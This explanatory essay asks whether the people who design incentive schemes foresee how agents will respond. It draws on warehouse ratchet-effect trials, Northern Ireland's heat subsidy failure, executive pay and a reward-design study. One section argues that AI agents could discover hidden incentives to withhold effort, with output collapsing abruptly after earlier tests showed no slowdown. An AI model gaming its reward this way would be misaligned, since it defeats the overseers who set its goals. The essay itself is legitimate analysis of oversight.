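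Suppose she would put in that effort for $8 but not for less. She works at 110 if she looks only at this month, but stays at 100 if she looks at both months. Economists use the term "ratchet effect" for holding back like this, after a phrase from Joseph Berliner's 1957 book on Soviet factories. Employers still have a sensible reason for such a rule. New machines and products keep changing how hard each task is, workers know the difficulty better than managers do, and recent speeds are the easiest evidence to use.

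In Abeler and colleagues' model, the reward that a worker perceives for one more unit of speed today is

$$\frac{w}{\eta_1}-\psi\,\delta\,\varsigma\,\frac{w\,e_2}{\eta_2^{2}}$$

Here *w* is the bonus rate ($100 in the example), η₁ and η₂ are the targets in the two periods, and *e*₂ is the worker's speed in the second period. The new target gives her own past speed a weight of ς, which is one half here, and δ is the discount she applies to later pay. The share of the later loss that she takes into account is ψ. She sees a reward of $1 for each extra item per hour when the ratchet is completely opaque (ψ = 0), and 50 cents when ψ = 1 and there is no discounting.

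### Two trials in a warehouse

The firm in the study runs warehouses that fulfil online orders. It let the researchers randomly assign 1,294 new hires to two groups, which faced the same fixed targets in their fourth to sixth weeks. The 631 workers in the treatment group knew that their next targets would be the average of their own speed in those weeks and that of experienced colleagues. The other 663 knew that their own speed would not affect their next targets.

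The treated workers were 0.1 per cent slower, with a confidence interval from 1.2 per cent slower to 1.0 per cent faster. Pay did affect speed at the firm. When it first introduced bonuses with fixed targets, speed rose by 12.5 per cent, and by 10.5 per cent among the workers most like these new hires. Abeler and colleagues calculated from the second figure that fully rational workers would have slowed by at least 5.5 per cent. The packer's sums roughly explain this estimate. If the ratchet cancels about half the reward for speed, it should undo about half the speed gained from the bonus.

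Workers might have kept up their speed because they feared losing their jobs. The firm's policy was to offer extra training, not dismissal, to workers more than 30 per cent slower than average, but workers may not have trusted it. Even if no worker dared to slow down by more than 20 per cent, the model still predicts a fall of at least 2.3 per cent, which lies outside the confidence interval.

A second trial gave people longer to learn. The researchers randomised 1,447 workers, of whom 1,338 started. For ten months, the treatment group's average speed set everyone's targets for the following month. Treated workers were 1.0 per cent slower than the others, with an interval from 2.1 per cent slower to 0.2 per cent faster. The gap widened slightly over the ten months, but no more than chance could explain.

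This trial is weaker evidence of misunderstanding than the first. A worker who shares a target with 150 others has almost no influence on it, and so loses very little by ignoring the ratchet. The response was indeed larger in smaller groups, at about 2 per cent in groups of around five. To find out whether the workers had understood the incentive but judged it too small to matter, the researchers had to put them in a setting where it was large.

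### What the workers noticed

The researchers invited the warehouse workers to an online experiment, in which people earned money by clicking a button in 90-second rounds. In the complex version, the target for the second round was the average of a person's first-round clicks and a random number close to 300. In the simple version, the experimenters subtracted first-round earnings from second-round earnings, so clicking in the first round earned nothing overall. Everyone then played two more rounds under the same rules. The rounds were minutes apart and the firm never saw anyone's answers, so discounting of future earnings and fear of dismissal could not affect the results.

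Under the complex version, workers averaged 441 clicks in the rounds where they should have held back. In the model, a fully rational worker would make about 400 at most, and perhaps far fewer. Under the simple version they averaged 338, close to the predicted 347. Afterwards the researchers asked how someone could earn the most from the last two rounds. Only 19 per cent mentioned the hidden incentive under the complex version, compared with 44 per cent under the simple one. Most of the workers had already spent months in the second warehouse trial, so experience had not taught them much.

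Some workers had learned how the scheme worked, or had understood it from the start. Abeler and colleagues could match 79 workers from the complex version to their records in the second trial. Those who had responded most to the incentive online were also about 6 per cent slower in the warehouse if they were in the treatment group. The sample is small, but the result suggests that a minority did exploit the scheme, even though the average effect was only 1 per cent.

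The simple version is clearer than the complex one, but it also cancels all of the first-round pay, while the complex version cancels only about half. Further experiments on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, help to separate these two explanations. In these experiments, reported in a 2023 working paper, the same researchers started from the simple version and added back one feature at a time.

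| Version | Share who mentioned the hidden incentive | How far clicks moved towards the rational optimum |
|---|---|---|
| Simple: stated in money, subtracted from later pay, no randomness | 80% | 98% |
| Adds a random element to the target | 71% | 85% |
| Also makes early speed raise the later target, not just reduce later pay | 58% | 26% |
| Also describes the effect in terms of targets, not money (the complex version) | 40% | 13% |

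Noise, an effect on the rate of later pay, and a consequence that workers had to translate into money themselves all made the scheme more opaque. The effect on later pay made the largest difference to behaviour, but it also changed the incentive. Leaving workers to work out the money themselves provides the clearest evidence, because it changed only the description, and the share of people who mentioned the incentive still fell from 58 to 40 per cent. Long or difficult instructions don't explain the pattern, since the simple version had slightly more words than the complex one and required a higher reading level.

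Responses also varied with scores on the Cognitive Reflection Test, three questions that each have an obvious but wrong answer. In the complex version, warehouse workers who got none or one right showed essentially no response to the ratchet, while those who got two or three right slowed somewhat. Mechanical Turk workers averaged 2 correct answers against the warehouse workers' 0.6, and in both versions more of them noticed the incentive. Education, skill at backward reasoning and a tendency to consider choices together did not consistently predict the response.

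### Who gained from the confusion?

According to the working paper, the firm benefited from workers' misunderstanding of the scheme. It would have had to raise bonus payments by at least 30 per cent to get the same effort from workers who understood it. The workers lost the equivalent of at least 6 per cent of an average weekly bonus by working harder than was worth their while.

If the workers had understood the scheme, however, the firm might have changed it. Abeler and colleagues simulated this under a wide range of assumptions about what motivates workers. In every case, profits were lower when workers fully understood the scheme. Full understanding made workers better off in some cases and worse off in others, because the firm's best response was sometimes to set tougher targets. In the extreme case, the targets are so high that nobody earns a bonus, so workers gain nothing by holding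 back. These simulations assume that the firm cannot cut the basic wage. If it could, understanding the scheme would not make workers better off.

An overseer who judged this scheme by its results would approve it, since it adjusted targets to changing conditions and barely reduced workers' effort. But the incentive to slow down remained, and the firm depended on its workers not noticing it. Some of its managers had apparently not considered the ratchet effect until the researchers raised it. The firm later refused to try a clearer version in the warehouse because it feared workers would slow down.

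In an early abstract of *Complexity and the Ratchet Effect*, Abeler, Huffman and Raymond hypothesized that firms can strategically add complexity to hide the ratchet effect. The project's grant description, UKRI's *Dynamic incentives and productivity*, suggests that workers might benefit too, through larger bonuses. Such a firm would have to hide the parts of the scheme that reduce effort while keeping clear the parts that increase it. Its workers would also have to overlook the hidden parts, rather than know that the employer is keeping something secret and worry about it.

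People who notice that they don't understand a scheme may value it less. *Subjective Complexity Under Uncertainty* (Valenzuela-Stookey, 2020) models a person who can evaluate only schemes with a limited number of distinct payoffs. If she is cautious, she values a more complicated scheme only as much as the best simple scheme that never pays more than it does. For example, a bonus that is equally likely to be $0, $10, $20 or $30 is worth $15 on average. If a worker can handle only two payoffs, the best simple scheme that never pays more than the bonus pays $20 in the two best cases and nothing otherwise. She therefore values the bonus at $10 and would prefer a certain $11. An employer who confuses this worker has to pay more to attract her. The seller in the earlier example of Martimort and Stole's theory also lost money when customers misread its prices. A principal gains from confusion only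 if the resulting mistake happens to work in its favour.

### Workers who do exploit their pay

Salespeople seem to be much better than warehouse workers at finding the weak points of a bonus plan. In *The Cost of High-Powered Incentives* (2014), Ian Larkin studied a large vendor of business software whose commission rate rose with the amount a salesperson sold in a quarter. Suppose the rate is 5 per cent on the first $1 million and 10 per cent after that. A $200,000 deal earns the salesperson $10,000 at the start of a quarter and $20,000 once sales have passed $1 million. If a 10 per cent discount persuades the customer to sign while the higher rate applies, the salesperson still earns $18,000, but the vendor loses $20,000 in revenue and only the date of the sale changes.

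Larkin found that the salespeople did time their deals in this way, accepting lower prices as a result. He estimated the cost to the vendor at 6 to 8 per cent of revenue. An accelerating commission shares one of the three features that hid the ratchet, because a sale today changes the rate on later sales. But the plan's rates are shares of revenue, single deals are large, and salespeople face the same problem every quarter. Those differences may explain why the salespeople noticed the effect on later pay when the warehouse workers did not, although the two studies also concern very different people.

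The ratchet effect appears readily in other settings. Sociological studies published in 1931 and 1952 describe factory workers who together held back their output and pressured colleagues to do the same. *Competition and the Ratchet Effect*, by Charness, Kuhn and Villeval, reports substantial ratchet effects in laboratory experiments, which competition in the labour market nearly eliminated. Competition doesn't rely on confusion, so it might still work with agents who understand their pay perfectly.

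### When the agent searches for the best response

Abeler and colleagues warn that ratchet effects could emerge quickly in a highly sophisticated workforce. They studied only people, so extending the warning to AI agents is an inference, but we can use their three features to reason about what would change.

A language model can translate targets into money in a single calculation, and a learning algorithm that receives its reward as a number doesn't need to do it at all. Noise slows learning, but it averages out over many attempts, which are easy to run in a simulation. The effect on later pay rates is a larger obstacle for people, because they have to consider pairs of choices. With 500 possible speeds in each of two periods, there are 250,000 pairs to compare, rather than the 1,000 options there would be if the periods could be considered separately. An ordinary computer can check all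 250,000 almost instantly. The kind of complexity that kept warehouse workers from noticing the ratchet is therefore unlikely to stop an agent that can calculate or practise from finding it. Schemes that are hard for computers too, like the planning problems in Littman and colleagues' proofs, might still offer some protection, but the overseer would find them just as hard.

A reinforcement-learning system can find the advantage of a slow start without understanding the rule. The racing boat that circled for points didn't need to understand its game either. What matters is whether the later reward counts in training. Imagine a robot in the packer's place, whose reward is the bonus minus running costs, and suppose that a speed of 110 costs $8 more to run than a speed of 100. The faster speed brings $10 now and loses $4.76 later, so it is worthwhile if

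$$10-4.76\,\gamma>8$$

which holds when the discount factor γ is below about 0.42. With γ = 0.2 the optimal policy is to work fast, and with γ = 0.9 it is to hold back.

In the formula for the worker's perceived reward, opacity and discounting appear only as a product, ψδ, so a short horizon has the same effect on today's choice as a failure to notice the future target. An engineer can therefore set a short horizon to keep the protection that the warehouse had by accident. However, the robot with γ = 0.2 would also ignore delayed rewards that the engineer wants it to pursue, such as the valuable parcel on the far shelf in the earlier example. The engineer also does not control the horizon of a language model that reads the contract and plans several months ahead.

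A stronger search can also find a different kind of exploit. The warehouse paid no bonus below a minimum output and nothing extra above a maximum. Abeler and colleagues show that, under one plausible set of assumptions about workers' motives, the worker's utility then has two separate peaks. At the first, the worker starts about 5 per cent slower than in the second period. At the second, the worker starts more than 70 per cent slower, gives up the first bonus, and then collects the maximum bonus against a target roughly a third lower. The second peak gives about 50 units of utility and the first little more than 30, but a worker who gradually slows down from the first peak becomes worse off before becoming better off. An agent that improves by small adjustments could therefore stay at the first peak indefinitely, while one that works through the whole schedule would go straight to the second,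 and the overseer would see output collapse with no gradual decline beforehand.

Agents' understanding of a complex scheme may improve a lot before they visibly start to exploit it. The working paper estimates that Mechanical Turk workers in the complex version acted as if they took 85 per cent of the hidden incentive into account, but their clicks had moved only 13 per cent of the way from ignoring it to the rational optimum. In the model, behaviour hardly changes as understanding improves from a low level, then changes sharply as understanding becomes nearly complete. The exact figures depend on the model's assumptions about effort and motivation. But if AI agents follow a similar curve, an overseer who tests a scheme on one generation of agents and sees no slowdown has learned little about how the next generation will respond.

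More capable agents do not always respond better to a scheme. In *Choosing Complexity* (Gill and Qiao, 2026), 307 students chose between an easier task and a harder, better-paid one. Students with higher scores on a reasoning test were only slightly more likely to choose the task that would earn them more. Bottman and Oblomkov's trained models sometimes settled on bluffing when honesty backed by reliable evidence would have earned more. Such failures can protect an overseer for a while, but they may disappear with longer training or a better model. They can also just as easily prevent an agent from finding the behaviour the overseer wants.

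Motivation offers more durable protection. In the online experiment, Abeler and colleagues gave one group of warehouse workers nothing for clicking in the last two rounds, and they still averaged 347 clicks, compared with 472 among those on normal pay. Workers who saw through the simple scheme therefore had a reason to keep clicking that had nothing to do with the scheme. But this motivation varied. Under the simple scheme, many people stopped clicking altogether, while many others clicked about 450 times, though some of those may not have noticed the incentive to slow down. An AI agent that values doing the job well might likewise keep working in a month when the bonus favours slowing down, whereas an agent that aims only for the bonus has no reason to.

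## Do the people who design and approve schemes for humans foresee their effects?

If agents can find the best response to a scheme, its overseers need to find it first. There are good reasons to expect overseers to do better than consumers at this. Most households in British Columbia lost too little by misreading their tariff to make studying it worthwhile, but their regulator was deciding for the whole province and could justify months of work. An overseer can also hire economists, build a model, compare thousands of households' bills and see how a similar scheme worked elsewhere.

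But the work of approving a scheme is usually divided among many people. Lawyers check that the rules are valid, economists compare costs with benefits, and a finance ministry looks at the budget. They can all do their jobs without anyone working out what a participant who wants to make money would do. Overseers may also learn more slowly than consumers. A household that misjudges its bill finds out within a month, whereas a government that overpays may not find out for years, and its officials don't lose their own money. Regulators in California and British Columbia had expertise and time, but their conservation tariffs saved no electricity.

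### A subsidy larger than the fuel bill

In November 2012 Northern Ireland's Department of Enterprise, Trade and Investment launched the non-domestic Renewable Heat Incentive (RHI) to encourage businesses to replace oil boilers with ones that burn wood and other biomass. The scheme offered them 20 years of payments for every kWh of heat they produced from renewable sources. Users of medium-sized biomass boilers could claim more than their fuel cost, which gave them a reason to produce heat that nobody needed (Northern Ireland Audit Office, 2022).

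The public RHI Inquiry later collected 1.2 million pages of documents and held 114 days of hearings. *The Report of the Independent Public Inquiry* (Coghlin, O'Brien and MacLean, 2020) traces how one overseer after another missed the problem.

The profit on a kWh of unneeded heat is the subsidy minus the cost of the fuel that goes into it:

$$\text{profit}=s-\frac{f}{e}$$

Here *s* is the subsidy per kWh of heat, *f* the price of a kWh of fuel and *e* the boiler's efficiency. In the department's papers, wood pellets cost 4.39p per kWh. Boilers lose some of that energy up the chimney, so officials estimated that a kWh of heat cost about 5.2p, which implies an efficiency of about 84 per cent. The subsidy was 5.9p. Each kWh of heat therefore earned the owner 0.7p more than its fuel cost, even if the heat escaped through open windows.

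Most of these boilers had a capacity of about 99 kW, just inside the band that earned 5.9p. A 99 kW boiler running at full power all year produces about 867,000 kWh. Its owner would spend roughly £45,100 on fuel and collect £51,200, making a profit of about £6,000 even if none of the heat was used. One installer advertised a fuel cost of 3.9p, which would raise the profit to about £11,000 a year.

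### The rate that Northern Ireland left out

Great Britain had launched a similar scheme a year earlier, but it paid for biomass heat at two rates. The higher rate applied to the first 1,314 hours of full output each year, or 15 per cent of the year. After that the rate fell to 1.9p. The higher rate was meant to repay the extra cost of buying a biomass boiler, and the lower rate to cover only the extra cost of running it.

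If Northern Ireland had paid 5.9p per kWh up to the same threshold and 1.9p beyond it, the owner of the 99 kW boiler could still have earned 0.7p on each of the first 130,000 kWh of wasted heat, or about £900 a year. Beyond the threshold, the owner would have lost 3.3p on each wasted kWh. Running the boiler all year and wasting all the heat would have cost the owner more than £23,000.

The second rate also limited what the government paid businesses that really needed a lot of heat. The consultants who set Northern Ireland's tariff assumed that a typical boiler would run for about 17 per cent of the year and aimed to give its owner a 12 per cent return. A boiler that runs for half the year earns about three times as much subsidy but costs the same to buy. In 2016 a government economist calculated that the return at that level of use was 73 per cent. Many of the scheme's users were poultry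 farmers, who heat their sheds for long periods, so they could earn such returns honestly.

The British officials had foreseen both problems. In an impact assessment of March 2011, they explained that the second rate would remove the incentive to waste heat and stop overpayment of heavy users. This is fairly good evidence that overseers can foresee what a subsidy rewards, although the officials' solution was incomplete. Coghlin and colleagues point out that a business could still profit below the threshold by installing several oversized boilers and running each for only part of the year. They did not assess how well the British scheme worked overall.

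Northern Ireland's single rate was easier to read than Britain's two rates but created a worse incentive, so anyone who chose the scheme with the shorter rules would have chosen the worse one.

### How the error survived

The department had hired the economic consultancy CEPA to recommend tariffs. In its June 2011 report, CEPA considered a second rate and rejected it because the proposed subsidies were all lower than the cost of fuel. Nobody could have made money by wasting heat at those rates, so the reasoning was sound on that point. But CEPA ignored the overpayment of heavy users and the chance that fuel prices would fall.

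After a public consultation, the department asked CEPA to look again at the tariffs and boiler sizes. In February 2012 CEPA recommended 5.9p for boilers between 20 and 100 kW. Its tables listed this tariff and the 4.39p fuel price a page apart, but it did not return to the question of a second rate. Its own spreadsheet had automatically flagged that the subsidy exceeded the cost of heat and had calculated a possible two-rate tariff. Nobody at CEPA acted on this, and the department never received the revised model. CEPA had done the work under time pressure and had made other mistakes. A director later accepted that several inputs were incorrect, and that the figures in CEPA's tables should have produced a higher tariff of 6.6p, which would have made wasting heat even more profitable.

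Officials copied the two figures into their papers and kept the old explanation. In March 2012 they told their minister that Northern Ireland did not need a second rate because the subsidy was lower than the fuel cost "in each instance". The head of the energy division asked whether any other tariffs needed a second rate. She told the inquiry that her team had told her that CEPA had rerun the model and found that none did. Nobody at CEPA remembered being asked, and the inquiry found no record of the question.

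The officials' reasoning about the tariff made the error hard to see. They started with the price of fuel, adjusted it for the boiler's efficiency to get 5.2p, and then added the other costs the subsidy was supposed to cover. By that reasoning, a subsidy above the fuel cost looks correct. Coghlin and colleagues call this reasoning a fundamental misunderstanding, because the scheme was meant to pay only the extra cost of using biomass instead of oil. Biomass was generally the cheaper fuel, so the tariff should have included nothing for fuel.

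Like consumers who iron, these overseers looked at an average and did not check the effect of an extra unit. A boiler costs the same to buy however long it runs. If an overseer spreads that cost over the heat a typical user will need and adds the result to the payment for every kWh, the total is right for the typical user, but the payment for an extra kWh is too high.

The later checks added little. The finance department approved the scheme without doing basic numerical checks and relied on assurances from the department that had proposed it. The minister relied on her officials and her special adviser to deal with the technical reports, and the adviser had not read any of CEPA's. The Assembly committee that scrutinised the scheme had four members of staff to cover almost every aspect of the economy. Any of these people could have caught the mistake, but most of them were working from a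 summary by someone who had missed it.

### The warnings

Ofgem, the British energy regulator, ran both schemes for the two governments and saw several of the dangers before the Northern Ireland scheme opened. In a review in November 2011, its lawyers warned the department that participants might install several small boilers to qualify for a higher rate. They proposed treating separate heating systems as one if they served the same purpose. The department took four months to pass the review to the outside lawyers who were drafting the rules, and Ofgem did little to follow it up.

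In June 2012 Ofgem advised the department to wait for new British rules that would let the government suspend the scheme if spending threatened to exceed the budget. Officials preferred to launch first, partly because they had promised their minister that the scheme would start by the end of September. They planned to add such controls later but did not do so in time.

The most important warning about wasted heat never reached the department. In July 2012 a biomass specialist at Ofgem compared the two sets of rules and told colleagues that removing the second rate increased "the likelihood of abuse and heat wastage". A lawyer copied the point into an internal comparison, but a more senior lawyer deleted it. He told the inquiry he had assumed the department knew what it was doing. Ofgem's fraud prevention strategy later wrongly described the Northern Ireland scheme as having a second rate.

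Other people warned about the drop in the subsidy at 100 kW, from 5.9p to 1.5p per kWh. Crossing that threshold reduced the payment for every kWh, so at 150,000 kWh a year, a 99 kW boiler earned £8,850 and a 100 kW boiler £2,250. Action Renewables, a charity, told the Assembly committee that applicants would choose boilers that were too small. In January 2013 a manufacturer complained that a farmer with two 99 kW boilers would receive nearly four times as much as a farmer with a single 200 kW boiler.

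The department replied that this could not happen, because the rules added together the capacity of boilers in the same heating system. That was true, but a farmer could avoid this by putting the boilers in separate systems. The RHI Inquiry found that the reply "completely misunderstood the point". When the minister's adviser asked what would happen if someone installed two boilers at different times, the head of the energy division told him the rules prevented it. The officials had not looked for what the rule still allowed.

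### What the installers worked out

Sheridan & Hood, which designed and installed biomass boilers, worked out within days that the scheme paid more than the fuel cost. Its managing director told the inquiry that competitors soon caught up. The company sent hundreds of leaflets explaining that a customer could spend £1,000 on fuel and receive £1,475 in subsidy, and a sister company painted "20 years of free heat" on its vans.

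Sheridan & Hood was open about this. Within three weeks of the launch, it had explained to another government department how the scheme could produce an income after heating costs. It had also asked the scheme's own officials and Ofgem about using several boilers. Its managing director assumed that the government was offering generous rates to attract early users and would reduce them later, as Britain did.

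Unlike the ratchet in the warehouse workers' bonus, the heat subsidy paid a fixed rate in pence per kWh, which customers could compare with the price of fuel. They did not even have to do this themselves, because an installer could make the comparison once and sell the result to hundreds of them. An overseer can no longer rely on most agents not understanding a scheme once somebody can profit from explaining it.

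Many civil servants told the inquiry that they first understood the scheme's incentive to waste heat when the head of the Audit Office published a report on it in July 2016. By then the scheme had closed to new applicants and was expected to cost Northern Ireland's budget an extra £140 million over the next five years. The department had tried to correct the scheme in November 2015 by introducing a second rate for new boilers, but users adapted so quickly that the subsidy per kWh hardly changed, which officials had also failed to foresee.

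### Was the scheme too complex, or the department too weak?

Coghlin and colleagues describe the scheme as novel, technically complex and potentially volatile. They also find that the department lacked the staff, skills and management to run it. These two findings explain different parts of the failure.

| What went wrong | What foreseeing it required | How hard was that? |
|---|---|---|
| Wasting heat was profitable | Comparing the subsidy with the fuel cost | Easy: both figures were in the department's papers |
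| Heavy users earned excessive returns | Repeating the calculation for longer hours of use | Fairly easy with a spreadsheet |
| Businesses installed several small boilers | Reading the rules as an installer would | Harder, but Ofgem's lawyers did it in 2011 |
| Spending exceeded the budget | Predicting demand in a new market | Very hard, though a spending limit would have made it unnecessary |

The first mistake did the most to discredit the scheme, and complexity does little to excuse it. Coghlin and colleagues conclude that officials needed no special expertise to see that the fuel cost less than the subsidy. The installers made that comparison within days of the launch, even if hindsight makes it look more obvious than it was.

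Complexity did contribute, though less directly. The officials did not fully understand CEPA's model, so they trusted its conclusions, including one that was out of date. The finance department received so many documents that hardly anyone read more than a fraction of them. People who believe a scheme is too complex for them may stop checking even the parts they could understand.

Understaffing and poor management explain why the mistake lasted. The team was small and lacked the knowledge to analyse what it received. There was no project plan to track risks, and a review due to begin in January 2014 never took place. Between late 2013 and the middle of 2014, nearly everyone who understood the scheme left. One junior official suggested in his handover note reviewing the small-boiler tariffs and considering a second rate "to prevent excessive payments", but nobody senior acted on it. Janette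 O'Hagan, a member of the public, also repeatedly warned the department between 2013 and 2015 that people were misusing the scheme, without success.

A better-run department would probably have corrected the tariff sooner, but it might still have struggled to predict demand or every way applicants would arrange their boilers. Even in Britain, where tariff cuts largely kept spending within budget, applications surged before each expected cut and then collapsed. The British scheme now looks likely to deliver only about a third of the renewable heat its designers projected.

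### Chief executives' pay

Inquiries investigate schemes that have failed, so the RHI cannot show how often overseers make mistakes. Company boards are a useful comparison because they set their chief executives' pay every year with professional advice, and large sums are at stake.

Much of that pay has come as share options, which give an executive the right to buy shares later at a price fixed now. Shue and Townsend (2017), in *Growth through Rigidity*, found that American boards tended to grant the same number of options from one year to the next. The number is easy to understand, but the options' value depends on the share price. Suppose a share costs $20 and an option to buy it at that price is worth $8. A grant of 100,000 options is then worth $800,000. If the share price doubles and nothing else changes, an option to buy at the new price is worth $16. A board that grants the same number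 again has doubled the executive's option pay to $1.6 million, even if it thinks it has left pay unchanged.

Share prices at the firms in the study rose by about 30 per cent a year during the technology boom of the late 1990s, enough to double the value of a grant of a fixed number of options in under three years. Shue and Townsend argue that this helps to explain why executive pay rose so fast. They find suggestive evidence that boards were following rules of thumb and confusing the number of options with their value, which is again a mistake about simple multiplication. However, some boards may have fixed the number deliberately, because it gives an executive a stronger reason to raise the share price and so make next year's grant worth more.

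Pay contracts have since acquired more parts, such as multiple performance measures with their own targets and time periods. Five measures with three payout levels each produce 243 possible combinations. Albuquerque, Carter and colleagues report in *Complexity of CEO Compensation Packages* that these contracts have become more complex over time, and that greater complexity tends to precede worse company performance. This fits the idea that boards and executives lose track of what the contracts reward, but companies heading for trouble may also add more conditions. Neither study tested whether directors or shareholders could predict what a contract would lead an executive to do, so the evidence about their understanding is indirect.

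### When experts predict well

Economists have tested experts' foresight more directly by asking them to forecast experiments. In *Predicting Experimental Results* (DellaVigna and Pope, 2018), online workers pressed two keys in turn for ten minutes, under different rates of pay and other kinds of encouragement. The researchers showed 208 academic experts the results of three versions and asked them to predict average effort in 15 others.

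The experts' average forecast came close to the results and beat 96 per cent of the individual forecasts. Averaging helps because some people guess too high and others too low. If workers press the keys 2,000 times and three experts predicted 1,700, 2,100 and 2,300, their errors average 233, but the average of their forecasts is off by only 33.

Many people in Northern Ireland's government departments also looked at one scheme, but they got no such benefit, because averaging works when people form their judgements separately. The officials, the finance department and the minister all relied on the same statement that the subsidy was below the fuel cost, so their agreement added almost no evidence that the statement was true.

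Seniority would not necessarily have helped either, since DellaVigna and Pope found no connection between experts' accuracy and their academic rank, citations, field or experience of similar settings. Experts as a group came closer to the results than non-experts, but they were no better at ranking the versions by the effort they produced, which may be all that matters to an overseer choosing between two schemes.

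DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025), in *Forecasting Social Science*, found similar results in a much larger collection of forecasts, covering 100 research projects. Forecasters on average overestimated how much a treatment would change, though their average forecast was still a good guide to which effects would be large. Expertise in the relevant field again made no difference. People who were more confident were less accurate, whereas in the earlier study confidence had been a modest sign of accuracy. A board or minister therefore has little reason to trust an adviser for sounding certain, and would do better to collect several independent forecasts. Some people were consistently better than others across studies, so keeping a record of past forecasts may help identify good forecasters.

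These results are encouraging for overseers who need to know how strongly people will respond to a familiar kind of incentive, but they are less relevant to a scheme like the RHI. DellaVigna and Pope's experts knew that the workers would be pressing keys and only had to predict how often. Northern Ireland's officials had to imagine that a farmer might heat an empty shed, or buy two small boilers instead of one large one. A closer test would be to give people a payoff rule and ask them what behaviour it leads to, as researchers have now done with experts in reinforcement learning.

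## Can experts predict what their reward functions reward?

An engineer who writes a reward function has several advantages over the officials in Northern Ireland. She knows the whole rule because she wrote it, she has studied how agents learn from rewards, and she can often train an agent and watch what it does. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) tested how far these advantages go in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*. They gave 30 people trained in reinforcement learning a task small enough for a computer to work out the correct answer.

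### Food, water and four numbers

The agent moves around a small grid for 200 steps. Food is in one corner and water in another, and walls block some moves. At each step the agent can move, eat or drink. It is hungry unless it has just eaten, and it can eat only when it is at the food and not thirsty. At each step it has a one-in-ten chance of becoming thirsty, and it then stays thirsty until it drinks at the water. The aim is to spend as many steps as possible without hunger, so the best behaviour is to drink, walk to the food, eat until thirsty, and walk back to the water.

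Participants chose four rewards, one each for when the agent was both hungry and thirsty, only hungry, only thirsty, and neither. They also chose a learning algorithm and its settings, such as the discount factor. The food and water changed corners each time a participant trained a new agent, and the reward function was supposed to work wherever the corners were. One correct reward function, which follows directly from the aim, gives 1 whenever the agent isn't hungry and 0 whenever it is. Every available algorithm could learn from that reward.

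The participants came from four American research universities. Seventeen were doctoral students, one was a postdoctoral researcher, and the rest were master's students or advanced undergraduates. Booth and colleagues counted anyone who had done research with reinforcement learning or passed an in-depth course on it as an expert, so some participants had much less experience than a professional engineer. Each participant had an hour and received $40, plus $10 if their agent finished in the top ten. The first 12 struggled with a six-by-six grid, so the researchers gave the other 18 a four-by-four grid.

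Booth and colleagues judged each reward function by its optimal policy, not by how well agents had learned from it. They found that policy using value iteration, which works out the best action in every situation, and checked whether it kept the agent fed as well as the best possible behaviour would. Of the 30 reward functions, 25 (83 per cent) passed when the food and water were as close together as possible, but only 14 (47 per cent) passed when they were as far apart as possible. In that second layout, the larger grid was harder, with 4 of 12 passing, but even on the small grid only 10 of 18 passed.

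All but one of the participants had added something to the simple reward, usually a bonus for not being thirsty or a penalty for being hungry. This practice, called shaping, can help a lot in tasks where success is rare, because an agent that has never succeeded has nothing to learn from. Researchers know ways of shaping a reward that leave the optimal policy unchanged, but improvised bonuses may change it. The participants didn't need to take that risk, because the simple reward would have worked.

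### The agent that never leaves the water

One participant chose rewards of −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.5 for being only hungry, 0.5 for being only thirsty, and 1.0 for being neither. With these rewards, an agent that stands at the water and keeps drinking is only hungry, so it earns 0.5 at every step without ever eating. The participant's numbers have this flaw even though they look sensible, with the lowest reward for the worst state and the highest for the best.

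A simplified count shows when that is worth doing. It ignores discounting and the 200-step limit, and it assumes that one drink always ends thirst and that the agent turns back for water as soon as it becomes thirsty. Let *D* be the number of steps between water and food, and let *x* = 0.9^*D* be the chance of walking that far without becoming thirsty. Thirst arrives after 10 steps on average, the walk back takes 10(1 − *x*) steps on average, and drinking takes one more. A round trip therefore lasts 21 − 10*x* steps. Adding up the rewards along the way gives

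$$\text{reward per step}=\frac{4.45+5.55\,x}{21-10\,x}$$

The table shows where the two totals come from.

| Average round trip | Reward per step | Steps spent, food 3 away | Steps spent, food 9 away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only hungry (walking out, drinking) | 0.5 | 3.4 | 6.5 |
| Neither hungry nor thirsty (eating) | 1.0 | 6.6 | 3.5 |
| Only thirsty (thirst arrives during a meal) | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
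| Hungry and thirsty (walking back) | −0.05 | 3.0 | 6.7 |
| Total steps | | 13.7 | 17.1 |
| Total reward | | 8.5 | 6.6 |
| **Average reward per step** | | **0.62** | **0.39** |

Staying at the water earns 0.5 per step, or about 0.45 if thirst can return in the same step as a drink. The trips earn more than that on the near map, where the agent does what the participant wanted, but less on the far map. The switch comes at a distance of between five and seven steps, even though the four numbers stay the same.

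In the same count, the trips keep the agent fed for 53 per cent of its steps on the near map and 23 per cent on the far one, while an agent that stays at the water is never fed. Moving the food a few steps therefore makes an ideal reward function useless. Anyone who tested it only on the near map would have seen the agent behave perfectly, and a longer test there would only have made them more confident.

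The participants could easily have had that experience. Food and water were at opposite corners in 4 of the 12 possible arrangements, and participants had to train at least three agents. Someone who trained only three had a 30 per cent chance of never seeing opposite corners. Even a test with food and water at opposite corners can mislead, because an agent standing at the water looks much like one that hasn't yet learned where the food is, and the designer might respond by training it for longer.

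The participant who chose these numbers also remarked during the session that a positive reward for being only hungry "is not the way to go", because the agent would collect it at the water instead of looking for food. But whether 0.5 is too high depends on the map, and finding out takes a calculation. If the reward were 0.2, trips on the far map would earn 0.27 per step, compared with 0.2 for staying at the water, so the agent would make the trips.

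### Judging states one at a time

Booth and colleagues asked participants to think aloud, and analysed what they said. Most (83 per cent) set their rewards by ranking how good it was to be in each state. One participant ranked the states, from best to worst, as neither hungry nor thirsty, only hungry, only thirsty, and both. That ranking led to a reward function whose optimal policy was to drink for ever. Only 30 per cent of participants mentioned that rewards add up over time, or that an agent might return to a state repeatedly.

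This mistake resembles spotlighting in its original sense, as when Liebman and Zeckhauser's patient treats care in January as free. The designers looked at the reward for a single step and overlooked the sum that the agent would maximise. Ironing is less similar because it is the opposite mistake, in which people start from a total and overlook the next unit. In all of these cases, people use one easily found number to answer a question about a whole schedule.

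A household that misreads its tariff acts on its own mistake, but the agent in the grid doesn't share its designer's mistake, because it is trained on the sum. It can therefore end up doing something the designer would have thought pointless. The designer's error is also harder to predict than a household's. Ironing implies a specific wrong price, which let Ito, and separately Rees-Jones and Taubinsky, test for it. Ranking the states doesn't imply a particular forecast, since the designer could have put 0.5 or 0.2 on hunger alone and still placed it between the best state and the worst.

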